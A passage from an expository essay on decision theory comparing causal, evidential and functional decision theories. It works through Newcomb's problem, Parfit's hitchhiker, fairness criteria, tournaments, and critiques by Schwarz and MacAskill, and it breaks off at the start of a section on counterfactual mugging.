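| A miracle overrides the agent at the moment of choice and makes it choose as one theory or the other recommends | Two-boxing wins by $1,000 |
| Actual agents who choose what one theory favours, against those who choose what the other favours | One-boxers win by $979,000 |
| Actual agents who apply one theory, against those who apply the other | Followers of EDT win by $979,000 |
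| A miracle intervenes when the agent's makeup is set, so that its later choices fit one theory or the other | One-boxing wins by $979,000 |
| A miracle intervenes at the same point, so that the agent applies one theory or the other | EDT wins by $979,000 |
| Agents whose makeup inclines them to adopt one theory on reflection, against those inclined to the other | Depends on whether they have done the reflecting, and on whether the predictor foresees it |
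| Programmers who build agents to prefer one option, against those who build them to prefer the other | Builders of one-boxers win by $979,000 |
| Programmers who accept one theory, against those who accept the other | A tie, if they build the agent before the prediction |

Two-boxing wins the first comparison because the prediction was about what the agent would have done without the miracle, so the contents of the opaque box stay the same and the other box adds $1,000. The last row is a tie because, before the prediction, CDT and EDT both favour being committed to taking one box, so programmers who accept either theory build the same agent.

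Several of the comparisons agree here only because of how the predictor works. Suppose instead that it uses only age, sex and education, and that these correlate with people's choices so closely that it is still right 99% of the time. Among actual people, one-boxers are still $979,000 richer on average. But a miracle that turned one person into a two-boxer, without changing their age, sex or education, would not change the prediction and would make that person $1,000 richer.

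Even the comparison between actual people is ambiguous. Suppose a perfect predictor invites every two-boxer to play but only one in 10,000 one-boxers. Among those who play, one-boxers get $1,000,000 each and two-boxers get $1,000. Among everybody, invited or not, one-boxers average $100 and two-boxers $1,000. Whether one-boxers do better therefore depends on whether the average should include people who were never invited.

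The post concludes that there is probably no fact about which decision theory is right, but the list is still useful to people who disagree. A defender of CDT or EDT can pick one comparison from it and argue that it is the one that matters.

### A policy-maker's measure

In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) complains that writers keep calling one theory better than another without saying what good performance is. He points out that the formulas of CDT and EDT can't serve as the measure, because they rate acts and the dispute is about theories. He proposes taking the position of a legislator or public official who could get everyone to follow one theory, perhaps through education. The better theory is then the one that would give the population higher average utility if everyone followed it.

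In Newcomb's problem, a population that follows theory *d* would average

$1,000 × P(they take both boxes under *d*) + $1,000,000 × P(the predictor expects one box under *d*)

Everyone takes both boxes under CDT and, if the predictor is accurate enough, everyone takes one under EDT. So the official has to know how far the choice of theory would change the prediction. Let Δ be the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing if everyone follows CDT, minus the same probability if everyone follows EDT. CDT then comes out ahead exactly when

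Δ < $1,000 / $1,000,000 = 0.001

If the predictor reads people's reasoning with 99% accuracy, Δ = 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, and EDT wins by $980,000 − $1,000 = $979,000. If the predictor uses only age, sex and education, and education doesn't include lessons in decision theory, Δ is 0 and CDT wins by $1,000. The usual description of Newcomb's problem fits either case, because it gives the predictor's accuracy but not how the predictor achieves it.

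This measure, which Sjölander calls objective, does use what would really happen instead of what the agents believe, but it isn't neutral between CDT and EDT. The official asks what *installing* a theory would bring about, which is a causal question. An official sympathetic to EDT could instead ask how well off people are, given that they follow a theory. With the predictor who uses age, sex and education, followers of EDT might be much richer than followers of CDT, because the same background that inclines them to EDT also gets them the million. But converting everyone else to EDT would cost each convert $1,000. The two officials would therefore disagree for the same reason that Erica and Chloe do.

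One of his general results fits this diagnosis. If agents' beliefs are correct, and a theory affects people's utility only through the acts it recommends, CDT never scores worse than EDT. This is unsurprising, because CDT recommends the act with the best average effect and the measure is the average effect.

His own proposal, personal decision theory, does better still under the same assumptions. Agents who follow it choose the act that would yield the most for them in particular, whereas his version of CDT uses the average across the population. If smoking would suit some people and harm others, each person then does what suits them. But correct beliefs are a far stronger assumption here, because the agent has to know for certain what each act would bring, like a rescuer who already knows which shaft the miners are in.

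### Tournaments

One way to try to avoid these questions is to let the theories compete. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran tournaments in which computer programs played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas against one another, and some people have suggested doing the same with decision theories. They would put followers of each theory in a simulated world full of predictors and police interrogators and see who ends up with the most.

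One theory would clearly be better than the others if it did at least as well as each of them on every problem, and better on some. The forum post *How can we compare decision theories?* expresses doubt that any theory could do this. It begins with the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where no strategy does as well as possible against every opponent. A strategy that ever cooperates does worse than it could have against an opponent who always defects, and one that starts by defecting does worse than it could have against an opponent who cooperates until the other player defects, then defects for good.

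The post then looks for a similar argument about decision theories. For any theory A, there is a problem in which a being who can read minds offers two envelopes. The left one holds $1 billion if the chooser is not using A to decide, and nothing otherwise. The right one holds $1,000. People who follow A can't get the billion, whichever envelope they take. So every theory loses to some other theory on some problem, and the result of a tournament depends on which problems the organisers include and how often each comes up.

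A simple example shows how much depends on this. One-boxers average $990,000 in each Newcomb problem and two-boxers $11,000, a gap of $979,000. Now add a demon who pays $1,000,000 to anyone disposed to two-box in Newcomb's problem and nothing to anyone else. If Newcomb problems make up a share *p* of all the problems and the demon makes up the rest, one-boxers come out ahead when

*p* × $979,000 > (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000

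which is true when *p* is above about 50.5%.

| Share of Newcomb problems | One-boxers' average | Two-boxers' average |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | $396,000 | $604,400 |
| 50% | $495,000 | $505,500 |
| 51% | $504,900 | $495,610 |
| 60% | $594,000 | $406,600 |

The size of the prizes matters as much as the frequency of the problems. If the demon pays only $10,000, one-boxers lead once Newcomb problems make up a little over 1% of the total, but they need about 99% if it pays $100 million. An organiser who counted victories instead of money would set the threshold at 50% in all these cases.

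The result also depends on what the players know. The table assumes that one-boxers keep taking one box whatever the odds. But if followers of EDT know that the demon makes up 60% of their problems, taking both boxes is strong evidence that they are the sort of person the demon pays. They will therefore take both and earn as much as anyone else. A commenter on the forum post makes a similar point about a being who secretly bases a later prize on what people did in an earlier problem. People who lose that prize lose it because they didn't know about it, and no decision theory could have helped them. The players' ignorance is a good answer to the demon example, but not to the example of the being with the billion, because followers of A gain nothing by knowing what that being is doing.

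An organiser could try to match how often each problem occurs in real life. One commenter wants the theory that is best under the true distribution of futures. Another replies that there is no true distribution, only what somebody knows, and that what people know will change. They also disagree about how much Newcomb's problem should count. One view is that anyone who thought they were facing it would more likely be the victim of a hoax, so perhaps a good theory could fail there if it did well on more common problems. The opposing view is that people meet weak versions of it all the time, since others treat them according to what they seem likely to do.

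If the weights are the organiser's credences, the tournament is an expected utility calculation about which theory to have, made before any particular problem comes up. Someone who thinks rationality is about the choice you face now, as in Newcomb's problem once the boxes have been filled, has no reason to accept the result.

The frequencies can also shift once others learn how people choose. Another comment on the post describes a rock, paper, scissors player who hires a scientist to watch the opponent. In 100 games the opponent plays paper 35 times, scissors 33 and rock 32, so the scientist recommends always playing scissors. This works until the opponent notices and switches to rock. Blackmailers and predictors could respond to a popular decision theory in the same way, and the old frequencies would then be a poor guide to how well its followers will do.

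Past results don't supply the weights either. Clifton and a co-author argue in *Winning isn't enough* that a method's record is a reason to trust it only if whatever made it succeed before is likely to be present in the next problem. Any belief about that must come from something other than the record. They cite the "no free lunch" theorems, which in this setting imply that a method's future performance depends on the distribution of future problems, however well it has done so far. Some learning methods have been proven to approach the best possible performance in the long run, but the proofs assume that the learner can keep trying and can see how each attempt turned out. Those assumptions don't always hold, since some mistakes are permanent and people who care about the very long-term future will never see most of the results.

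### Fair problems

The usual way to exclude demons is to count only fair problems. A problem is fair if its payoffs depend on what the agent does or would do, and not on how it decides or which theory it uses. The billion-dollar envelope is unfair because it penalises people for using theory A, even if they make the same choice as everybody else. Some restriction like this is necessary because, without one, every theory would lose on some problem.

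Fairness doesn't by itself rank CDT and EDT. Wells shows that followers of EDT end up poorer in the game with the cheque and the light, which is fair. Right-handed button-pressers who follow standard CDT end up poorer in another fair game. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, likewise concludes that EDT isn't vindicated when its followers get rich in Newcomb problems, because their success doesn't generalise.

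The definition matters most in the case for FDT. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) claim that FDT does at least as well as CDT and EDT in every fair problem, and often better. They count a problem as fair if the agent has no false beliefs about it and nothing affects the payoff except the agent's "actual and counterfactual behavior in the dilemma at hand".

The last five words matter for the demon who pays people disposed to two-box. The demon rewards behaviour, so the looser definition includes it, but the stricter definition excludes it because the behaviour belongs to a different problem. It is hard to see why that difference should count. A bank that sets its terms by how an applicant treated earlier lenders also responds to behaviour in another situation, and nobody would call its offer an unfair test of how to handle money. The stricter definition is also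 hard to reconcile with a common defence of Newcomb's problem, that the predictor only does what people ordinarily do when they respond to someone's character. People show their character across many situations, so if responding to it is fair, it's not obvious why the demon should be excluded.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, his published critical referee report on a paper about FDT, Schwarz asks what "depends" means. Saying that the outcome depends on the agent's behaviour could mean that the behaviour is evidence about the outcome. On that reading, followers of EDT will often do better than followers of FDT, and will say that this is the right standard. Yudkowsky and Soares mean a different relation, in which the prediction depends on the choice because the predictor works out what the agent's own reasoning would produce. Schwarz expects defenders of CDT to accept that relation as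 relevant but still deny that Newcomb's problem is fair, because the winnings also depend on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. He grants that on some reading followers of FDT may do better over the long run in many fair problems, but he calls it "a very special and peculiar reading, tailored to FDT".

The predictor who uses age, sex and education is a good test of his point. The problem is fair on the evidential reading, because people's choices are excellent evidence of what they will get, but unfair on the other reading, because the predictor would have made the same forecast however the agent reasoned. The players can't tell this game from the one in which the predictor simulates them, and a stranger who knew only the predictor's record couldn't say whether the game was fair.

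A defender of the definition could drop the claim to neutrality and say that fair problems are the ones that matter, because the world mostly responds to what people do and seldom to how they think. That belief is reasonable, but it is about how often different problems occur, so it brings back the difficulty of weighting them. It also has exceptions. Sjölander imagines that following CDT makes people excessively introspective and so less happy. His official would count that unhappiness against CDT, but the definition of a fair problem excludes it because it comes from the method of deciding and not from the choice.

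People can also have aims about how they decide. Someone may want to help a friend without first calculating whether it is worth the trouble. For that person, helping is worth less if they calculate first. The payoffs therefore depend on how they decide, which makes the problem unfair by definition. A theory that made them calculate every time would score no worse on a test restricted to fair problems, even though they would be failing by their own aims.

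## What is judged: an act, a disposition or an algorithm

A test limited to fair problems scores a theory by what its followers choose and what they get as a result. It leaves open whether the thing that won or lost is the single act, the disposition behind it, or the reasoning that produced it. A story from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) shows how much judgments of these three can differ.

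A hitchhiker is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take him to the city if he will pay her when they arrive. She can't make him pay once he is there, but she is good at telling whether people mean what they promise. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the driver wants $1,000, death is as bad for the hitchhiker as losing $1,000,000, and the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy. Suppose also that he cares only about his life and his money.

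Once he is in the city, paying costs him $1,000 and gets him nothing, so CDT recommends keeping the money. EDT does too, because he already knows he is safe and paying would only be bad news. But if he knows in the desert that he will reason like this, he can't sincerely promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave him there.

| | Driver reads him correctly (99%) | Driver misreads him (1%) | Average |
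|---|---|---|---|
| Disposed to pay | Lives and pays: −$1,000 | Dies: −$1,000,000 | −$10,990 |
| Disposed not to pay | Dies: −$1,000,000 | Lives and keeps the money: $0 | −$990,000 |

The disposition to pay is worth $979,010 to him on average, and it would still be worth having if the driver read people only slightly better than chance. So the act of paying is a loss, even though the disposition that leads to it is a gain.

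Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this is Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes in another setting. The hitchhiker who pays is like Fred, who could see the million and still left $1,000 behind. Yet many people who think Fred was foolish would pay the driver. One explanation Yudkowsky and Soares offer is that refusing to pay means betraying someone who saved your life. If that is people's reason, their approval of paying is weak evidence about a hitchhiker who cares only about himself.

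### Success as the test of a way of choosing

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier judged dispositions first. He thought a disposition was rational if someone who had it could expect to do at least as well as with any other, and that acting on a rational disposition was then rational too. On this view, the hitchhiker should pay. Edward McClennen reached the same conclusion in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) by considering plans. His "resolute" chooser settles on the best plan and carries it out, even if one of the steps would look like a mistake to someone who hadn't already adopted the plan.

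Greene finds a gap in each proposal. Gauthier doesn't specify the time from which to judge a disposition or plan. The best plan is to take one box if judged before Newcomb's predictor acts, but both if judged afterwards. McClennen judges from the moment the person actually made a resolution. But people in Newcomb's problem usually hear about the prediction only after the predictor has filled the boxes, so they have had no chance to make one, and on McClennen's theory they should take both. The hitchhiker does have that chance, because the driver tells him her terms before she decides.

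Gauthier later retreated to the view that people should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves them better off than if they had never adopted it. The hitchhiker should still pay, because he is $999,000 better off than if he had never undertaken to pay and had died in the desert. But suppose someone threatens to ruin both himself and a rival, and the rival refuses to give in. Carrying out the threat would leave him worse off than if he had never made it, so he should back down, even if people known to carry out their threats do better on average. Greene counts the revised view as a failure by the standard of success, because it gives up a profitable disposition. Gauthier evidently thought that some acts were too harmful to the person doing them to be rational, however useful it was to be disposed to do them.

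Parfit applied that thought to the hitchhiker as well. He agreed that it can be rational to make yourself disposed to do something, but denied that this makes it rational to do it. In one of his examples, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that briefly makes him thoroughly irrational, so that threats no longer work on him. It is rational for him to take the drug even though he then acts irrationally, which Parfit called "rational irrationality". In the same way, it is rational for the hitchhiker to turn himself into someone who pays, but he acts irrationally when he does pay.

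Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind yourself to an act, it should be rational to behave as though you had, which also saves the trouble and expense of finding a way to bind yourself. They add that using a correct theory should be rational by that theory's own standard, whereas by CDT's standard, its followers should stop using it in future dilemmas of this kind if they can. Some causal theorists accept this consequence. Yudkowsky and Soares also ask us to imagine hiding decision theory textbooks from a daughter for fear that she would come to believe the correct theory and do worse in life.

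Parfit's distinction offers an answer to the last point. A parent in Stalin's Russia might have hoped that a daughter would believe everything the party told her, because she would be safer, but her safety would not have made any of it true. Whether the comparison is fair depends on whether accepting a decision theory is like accepting a belief.

### Is a way of choosing like a belief?

In *Justifying Rational Choice*, Verbeek argues against a view he finds in Gauthier and McClennen, that success is both necessary and sufficient to justify a way of choosing.

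Verbeek begins with David Velleman's argument that picking a method of choosing because it will bring success is itself a choice, and we need a method for making it. So we have assumed the answer we were looking for. Verbeek is not sure this works, because a pragmatist can say that success is the only standard and that nothing further needs proving. Picking a method for its success is circular only if accepting a method means believing that it is correct.

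In the toxin puzzle, a millionaire will pay you $1,000,000 if you form the plan today to drink a toxin tomorrow that would make you ill for a day or two. You get the money for forming the plan, whether or not you drink. By tomorrow you will have no reason to drink, so only a resolute chooser can convincingly plan to. *Being* resolute earns you the money, apart from anything resoluteness leads you to do. A pragmatist counts this in favour of resoluteness. A critic compares it to being paid to believe something, which is no evidence that the belief is true.

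Verbeek sides with the critic because he thinks rational action is like rational belief. Careful inquiry sometimes leads to false beliefs and guesswork to true ones, so we call a belief rational because of how someone arrived at it. He thinks an act's rationality likewise depends on how someone chose it, not on whether it succeeds. Gauthier had objected that people can sometimes see that an ill-supported belief would make their lives go better, as in Stalin's Russia, but can never see this about an irrational act while they are doing it. Verbeek answers that success in action corresponds to truth in belief, not to the benefits of holding the belief. Nobody can see that a belief is true while having no support for it, because seeing that it is true is support. Verbeek asks only that people have a justified belief that their method of choosing will succeed.

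Verbeek's weaker standard protects a good method from blame for bad luck. But the hitchhiker can work out in advance that he will die 99 times in 100 if he judges each act on its own, so his trouble is not bad luck. He could hardly be justified in believing that this method will succeed in the desert, although it succeeds in the city. So the standard still leaves open where to apply it.

Verbeek's last argument is that success may be unclear. In one example, a person wants to minimize their greatest possible regret, the difference between the prize they got and the best prize they could have had. They can take lottery B now, or give it up and choose later between A and C. The prizes depend on which of three events happens.

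| Lottery | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 | Greatest regret with all three on offer | Greatest regret with only A and C on offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5 | $2 | $10 | $8 | $8 |
| B | $10 | $5 | $1 | $9 | – |
| C | $0 | $10 | $4 | $10 | $6 |

At the start they like A best, but once B is gone they prefer C. A resolute planner ends up with A. A planner who foresees the change of preference takes B straight away, and one who doesn't look ahead ends up with C, the lottery they liked least at the start. Resoluteness seems to win, but only if the first ranking is the right one. Verbeek thinks it is right in this case, because someone who cares about regret should still care about having given up B.

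He thinks other cases go differently. Someone who would like to try an addictive drug once, but foresees being unable to stop, should not try it. A young boy who finds girls repulsive, but has noticed that older boys come to like them, should let his preferences change rather than enrol in an all-male military school to preserve them. Each way of planning is right for some people, and we have to know what matters in a person's life to tell which is right for them. The hitchhiker's case is simpler because he always prefers a free rescue to a paid one, and a paid one to death. He and his critics can therefore agree about what success is and still disagree about whether the act, the disposition or the algorithm has to achieve it.

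### Greene's experiments

Greene defends what he calls "success-first" decision theories. Their supporters find out which choosers do best and build the theory from that, instead of deducing it from axioms. He compares this to testing a medicine, where the researcher varies the treatment and observes the patient's health while controlling for everything else. Decision theorists do this with thought experiments.

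He takes the idea from the economist Thomas Schelling. Two people in separate rooms each name heads or tails, and both win a prize if their answers match. Standard game theory gives them no reason to prefer either answer, so they should choose at random and win half the time. In practice most people say heads, so they win much more often. Schelling thought that if players need some rule to do better than chance, the best rule they can find is rational, whatever the reasoning behind it.

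In Greene's method, the theorist first describes everything in the agent's beliefs that bears on the choice, then imagines a situation in which those beliefs are accurate and the agent has unlimited time to think. Finally, the theorist works out the average results for different acts, or for people who use different theories. Greene leaves out situations that reward or punish people for the theory they hold, much as others restrict the comparison to fair problems.

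The method gives two results for the hitchhiker, depending on what the experimenter varies. If the experimenter varies the act, the experiment begins in the city, and paying loses the hitchhiker $1,000. If the experimenter varies the theory, the experiment begins when the hitchhiker could first adopt one, before the driver has looked at him. Adopting a theory that recommends paying then gains him about $979,000. Greene thinks the dispute over Newcomb's problem is mostly about what to vary, and that arguments about the right formula for expected utility distract from this.

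He prefers to vary the theory. People can fail because they are weak, misinformed or unlucky, and he finds it odd to count their rationality as another handicap. But Parfit could accept every such experiment's result and still say that it measures whether a theory is useful to have. The method shows what follows from each choice of variable, but an experimenter needs some other reason for choosing one.

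It is also limited in cases where the predictor made the forecast before the agent was born, because nothing the agent believes can have affected that forecast. Greene says that an experiment on such a case tests whatever produced the agent rather than how well the agent makes decisions. Christopher Meacham had tried to avoid problems of timing by asking which strategy people would have bound themselves to before they had any evidence. Greene objects that the best strategy depends on whether a particular prediction has already been made, which someone without any evidence can't tell.

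### How functional decision theory works

FDT avoids the problem by treating a decision as the output of a mathematical function, which takes in an agent's beliefs and goals and returns an act, rather than by asking about time or causes. Yudkowsky and Soares compare two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If both work out 6288 + 1048, both will show 7336, although neither affects the other, because each display depends on what the sum comes to. They call this connection between the displays "subjunctive dependence". If both calculators also happen to be pink, that is only a coincidence, and replacing one with a green calculator would not change the colour of the other.

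They introduce the theory with a Prisoner's Dilemma between an agent and her psychological twin, who reasons exactly as she does. The two are in separate rooms and can't communicate. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, that one gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A follower of FDT reasons as follows:

1. My decision is the output of a certain function, and my twin's decision is the output of the same function.
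2. Suppose the function returns "cooperate". Then we both cooperate, and I get $1,000,000.
3. Suppose it returns "defect". Then we both defect, and I get $1,000.
4. The first is better, so the function returns "cooperate".

A follower of CDT changes only her own act in imagination and leaves her twin's alone. Defecting then pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does. Her twin thinks the same, and they leave with $1,000 each. In general, under FDT,

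EU(A) = P(O₁ if the function returns A) × U(O₁) + … + P(Oₙ if the function returns A) × U(Oₙ)

EDT also favours cooperating with the twin, but it differs from FDT when a correlation doesn't come from shared reasoning. In one of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, a homeowner has heard a rumour of termites that would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and very accurate predictor finds out the truth and sends her a letter only if either there are no termites and she will pay him $1,000 when she reads it, or there are termites and she won't pay. If she follows EDT, she pays when the letter comes, because given the letter, paying means she has no termites. But paying doesn't affect whether she has them. Followers of EDT therefore pay $1,000 whenever their houses have no termites, while followers of CDT and FDT don't pay.

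In the hitchhiker's case, the function takes "I am safe in the city" as an input, and the driver has predicted what it will return. When the hitchhiker considers refusing to pay, he therefore has to imagine that she probably left him in the desert, even though he can see the city around him. The calculation is the same as in the first table, so he pays. FDT is updateless in this respect, because it counts the outcome in which he never reached the city.

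Followers of FDT get more than followers of CDT in Newcomb's problem, more than followers of EDT in XOR blackmail, and more than both in Parfit's hitchhiker. Based on these results, Yudkowsky and Soares say they have found no intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses, although they admit that they have no formal definition of fairness. They also answer the argument that taking both boxes dominates taking one. That argument holds the prediction fixed, and they reply that if the prediction has to change along with the choice, taking one box yields more.

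Functional decision theory also has a large gap, which its proponents acknowledge. To use it, an agent needs to know what depends on the output of its decision function, and nobody has a general method for finding out. The examples include this information. We can be confident about the twin because we are told that she reasons in the same way as the agent, but in ordinary life we would have to work that out.

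### Schwarz's criticisms

Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* begins with a case in which he finds the advice of functional decision theory (FDT) "insane". A blackmailer will reveal something you did, and ruin you, unless you make a single payment of $1. You are certain that you will never be in this position again. FDT recommends refusing, because people who would refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz replies that you *are* being blackmailed, and you can't choose not to be.

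Yudkowsky and Soares have a version with larger sums. Exposure of the secret would cost the victim $1,000,000, and the blackmailer demands $1,000, but only from people she predicts will pay. Suppose she wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of the people who would refuse. Refusers then lose $900 on average and payers lose $1,000, so FDT recommends refusing, even to someone who has received the letter and knows the blackmailer has made a mistake. If her error rate were above 0.1%, FDT would recommend paying.

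Schwarz admitted that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises, so he turned to the claim about performance. Among people who have received the letter, followers of CDT do better by $999,000. Followers of FDT do better only if we also count how rarely they receive it. A commenter on his post replied that situations where CDT does better are less common than those where FDT does. Schwarz agreed that selfish followers of FDT often do better on average across a population. He thought it more appropriate to ask which theory gives better results over a wide range of problems, however people came to face them, but said he couldn't prove this either. Erica and Chloe had the same dispute about grouping.

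In another of his cases, a man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that having them would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, he would probably never have been born, so FDT recommends having them. If he follows FDT, he ends up miserable, whereas a follower of CDT in his position remains childless and content.

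The commenter objected that the story makes no sense if the father was certain to choose as the son does, because each ancestor would need another ancestor who faced the same choice. Schwarz answered that the father only has to be likely to choose as the son does. A defender of FDT could also say that its followers exist more often. But that argument treats never being born as a loss to somebody, which is much stranger than counting death in the desert as one.

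Schwarz accepts that it is useful to be able to resist blackmail and cooperate, but he thinks people can get the same benefit by wanting different things. A proud man who would rather ruin himself and his blackmailer than give in will refuse to pay under CDT, and blackmailers will leave him alone. Similarly, a hitchhiker who minds breaking a promise more than losing $1,000 will pay because it is the best act by his own values, and the driver can see that he will. This doesn't help a purely selfish hitchhiker, who can't start caring about promises just because it would be convenient, but it weakens the argument that people who keep their word must be using something other than CDT.

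Schwarz's most technical criticism concerns the word "if" in FDT's formula. What a function returns for a given input is a mathematical fact, so supposing that it returns something else means supposing a mathematical falsehood. In ordinary mathematics anything follows from a falsehood, so we could conclude that if FDT recommended two boxes, the opaque box would be empty, and also that it would hold a million. Schwarz suggests that the agent might instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", which is an ordinary supposition about a disposition. He doesn't see why Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to suppose something impossible.

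They reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproven conjecture were false, and that an agent has to answer only narrow questions about predictions of what it will choose. The comparison works best while the agent doesn't yet know what it will choose. It helps less later, because by their own account a competent follower of FDT is almost certain that it will take one box and must still work out what would happen if it took both.

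### The bomb in the left-hand box

The best-known example in the philosopher William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) is called Bomb. You must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will certainly burn you to death if you take that box. The right one is empty, but it costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, simulated you to find out which box you would choose. If she expected you to take the right box, she put the bomb in the left one; otherwise she put nothing in it. Only one in a trillion trillion of her predictions is wrong. She left a note saying that she expected you to take the right box. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your choices again.

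FDT recommends taking the left box. Someone who would take it even after seeing the note will almost always find no bomb there, and will save the $100. If we value a life at $1,000,000, as in the hitchhiker's case, the chance of burning has an expected cost of a millionth of a trillionth of a dollar. For FDT to recommend the right box, death would have to be as bad as losing about $100 trillion trillion.

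MacAskill thinks this recommendation is plainly wrong. You can see the bomb and know exactly what will happen if you take either box. He holds that when no uncertainty is left, a rational person takes the option with the better outcome.

Defenders of FDT reply that the story begins after an event so unlikely that we have no feeling for it. If a trillion trillion people who would take the left box met this predictor, about one would burn and the rest would be $100 better off than people who take the right box. They say that judging the theory by that one person is like judging a lottery ticket by the draw. Some also think you can't tell whether you are the real chooser or the predictor's simulation. If you might be the simulation, taking the left box could cause the predictor to leave the bomb out of it. In 2020 a commenter made a similar reply to Schwarz about his blackmail case, and Schwarz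 answered that he was sure he was real and that nothing he chose could make him hypothetical.

The first reply is correct about the averages, but MacAskill wasn't disputing them. He asked what someone should do in front of the bomb, when they already know that they are the exception. The hitchhiker in the city is in the same position on a smaller scale, since he knows he is safe and gains nothing by paying. Anyone who says that he should pay because people who pay do better on average needs to explain why that reason doesn't also apply to the bomb. If they reject that reason in front of the bomb, they need a different one for paying the driver, such as gratitude or honesty.

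MacAskill also objected that whether two machines run the same algorithm depends on how people read their symbols. Suppose a foreign calculator shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the foreigners use the sign as we do, the two calculators compute different functions. If they use it to mark positive numbers, the calculators compute the same function and display the answer differently. Nothing inside the machines determines which reading is correct. He argued that this makes running the same algorithm a poor basis for a decision about life and death.

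He also imagined a series of predictors, from one that relies on a crude statistic about people's backgrounds to one that simulates them in detail. Somewhere along the series FDT must switch from recommending two boxes to recommending one, although the money and the accuracy stay the same. Defenders have a fairly good answer, because Yudkowsky and Soares allow the prediction to depend less on the algorithm when the predictor's model is imperfect, so the dependence can grow gradually along the series. With the usual prizes, FDT recommends one box once changing the algorithm's output would shift the chance of a full box by more than 0.001. This switch is no odder than any other choice that changes when a probability crosses a threshold. But the answer works only if there is a fact about how strongly the prediction depends on the algorithm, and the calculator example casts doubt on that.

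### Two ideas of what an agent is

Another objection is that comparing scores can't settle anything between FDT and CDT, because the theories define the agent differently. Under CDT the agent is one person in one room, while under FDT it is an algorithm that may be running in several places. The twin's dilemma therefore has two players under CDT and, in effect, one player in two rooms under FDT. Anyone who thinks of themselves as the algorithm can use the causal theorist's own rule of asking what their choice will bring about, and cooperate, so the higher score comes from how the agent is described rather than from a better rule for choosing.

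In a parody called "genetic decision theory", an agent is a set of genes, so identical twins are one agent and whatever one decides, the other decides too. A follower of the theory therefore cooperates with their identical twin, expects $1,000,000, and claims that genetic decision theory performs better than CDT. Nobody would accept this as a reason to think of themselves as a set of genes.

The obvious reply is that genetic decision theory is wrong about twins, because identical twins sometimes choose differently. If a follower of the theory cooperates and the twin defects, the follower gets nothing and would have got $1,000 by defecting. We can therefore test who counts as a copy by checking whether the supposed copies do the same thing. On this view, CDT fails the same test when its followers face a predictor that contains an accurate model of them, because they decide as if no such model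 existed.

People who make the objection can accept most of this. They agree that the genetic view is bad, but say we know this from its false predictions, not from how much money its followers win. They would first compare ideas of what an agent is by their accuracy, and only then compare rules for choosing. A causal theorist can also admit that the predictor has a perfect copy of them and still deny that this matters, because nothing they do now will affect what the copy did. The test can show that two choices always match, but not that someone who makes one should take credit for the other.

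The test is also harder to interpret when the match is imperfect, as it nearly always is between people. The selfish prisoner in the earlier example was 80% confident that he and his partner would make the same choice. That figure is all he needs to apply EDT, but to apply FDT he has to know whether they run the same algorithm and sometimes make mistakes, or run different algorithms that usually agree. He might not find out even after watching his partner make many choices.

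## Before or after learning: whose prospects count

Under FDT, the hitchhiker should pay even when he is already safe in the city, and the person in front of the bomb should take the box that will burn them. In both cases, FDT still counts possibilities that the agent can see did not come about. Someone could think of themselves as an algorithm without counting those possibilities, but the two ideas are hard to separate in these examples because the agent's reasoning also affects which possibility comes about. In a puzzle from 2009, a coin toss determines this instead.

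### Counterfactual mugging

The puzzle comes from Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). An agent meets Omega, a being that never lies and can predict what people would do. Omega has just tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and it asks the agent for $100. It explains that if the coin had landed heads, it would have paid the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would hand over $100 on tails. The agent learns of the arrangement only now and will never meet Omega again, and paying has no other effects.

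| | Heads | Tails | Average before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay on tails | +$10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Would refuse on tails | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Nesov adds that the coin was deterministic, so it landed the same way in practically every branch of the universe, if the universe has branches. The agent therefore can't suppose that another version of them is collecting the $10,000 somewhere. Nesov then asks whether giving up $100 for a benefit that is only counterfactual is "an example of winning".

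CDT and EDT both recommend refusing, because the agent knows how the coin landed and paying neither causes anything good nor is evidence of it. An updateless agent pays. Such an agent compares policies, each of which assigns an act to every observation they might make, as if they had made none of those observations. They then follow the best policy whatever they observe.

A follow-up post, *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, examines where the two probabilities of one half in the $4,950 calculation come from. They were the right credences before the toss. But the agent's credence in tails is now 1, so the ordinary formula gives −$100 for paying and $0 for refusing. Anyone who still uses one half needs a justification other than the agent's current beliefs.

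One possible reason is that the agent still cares about the branch that didn't happen. Give the actual branch a weight of 1 and the other branch a weight of *w*. Paying is then worth

*w* × $10,000 − 1 × $100

which is more than nothing when *w* is above 0.01. An updateless agent has a *w* of 1, because the coin was fair and learning the result makes no difference to the weights. An agent who cares only about what actually happens has a *w* of 0. There is a lot of room between the two, and someone who cared about the lost branch just a fiftieth as much as the actual one should pay. The threshold is this low only because the prize is so large. If Omega had offered $150 on heads, *w* would have to be above two thirds.

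According to LessWrong's *Counterfactual mugging*, an entry on the forum where much of this discussion took place, people generally agree that anyone who can commit in advance to paying Omega should do so. For example, they could sign a contract to lose $1,000 if they ever refuse. People disagree about what someone who made no such commitment should do.

### The case for paying anyway

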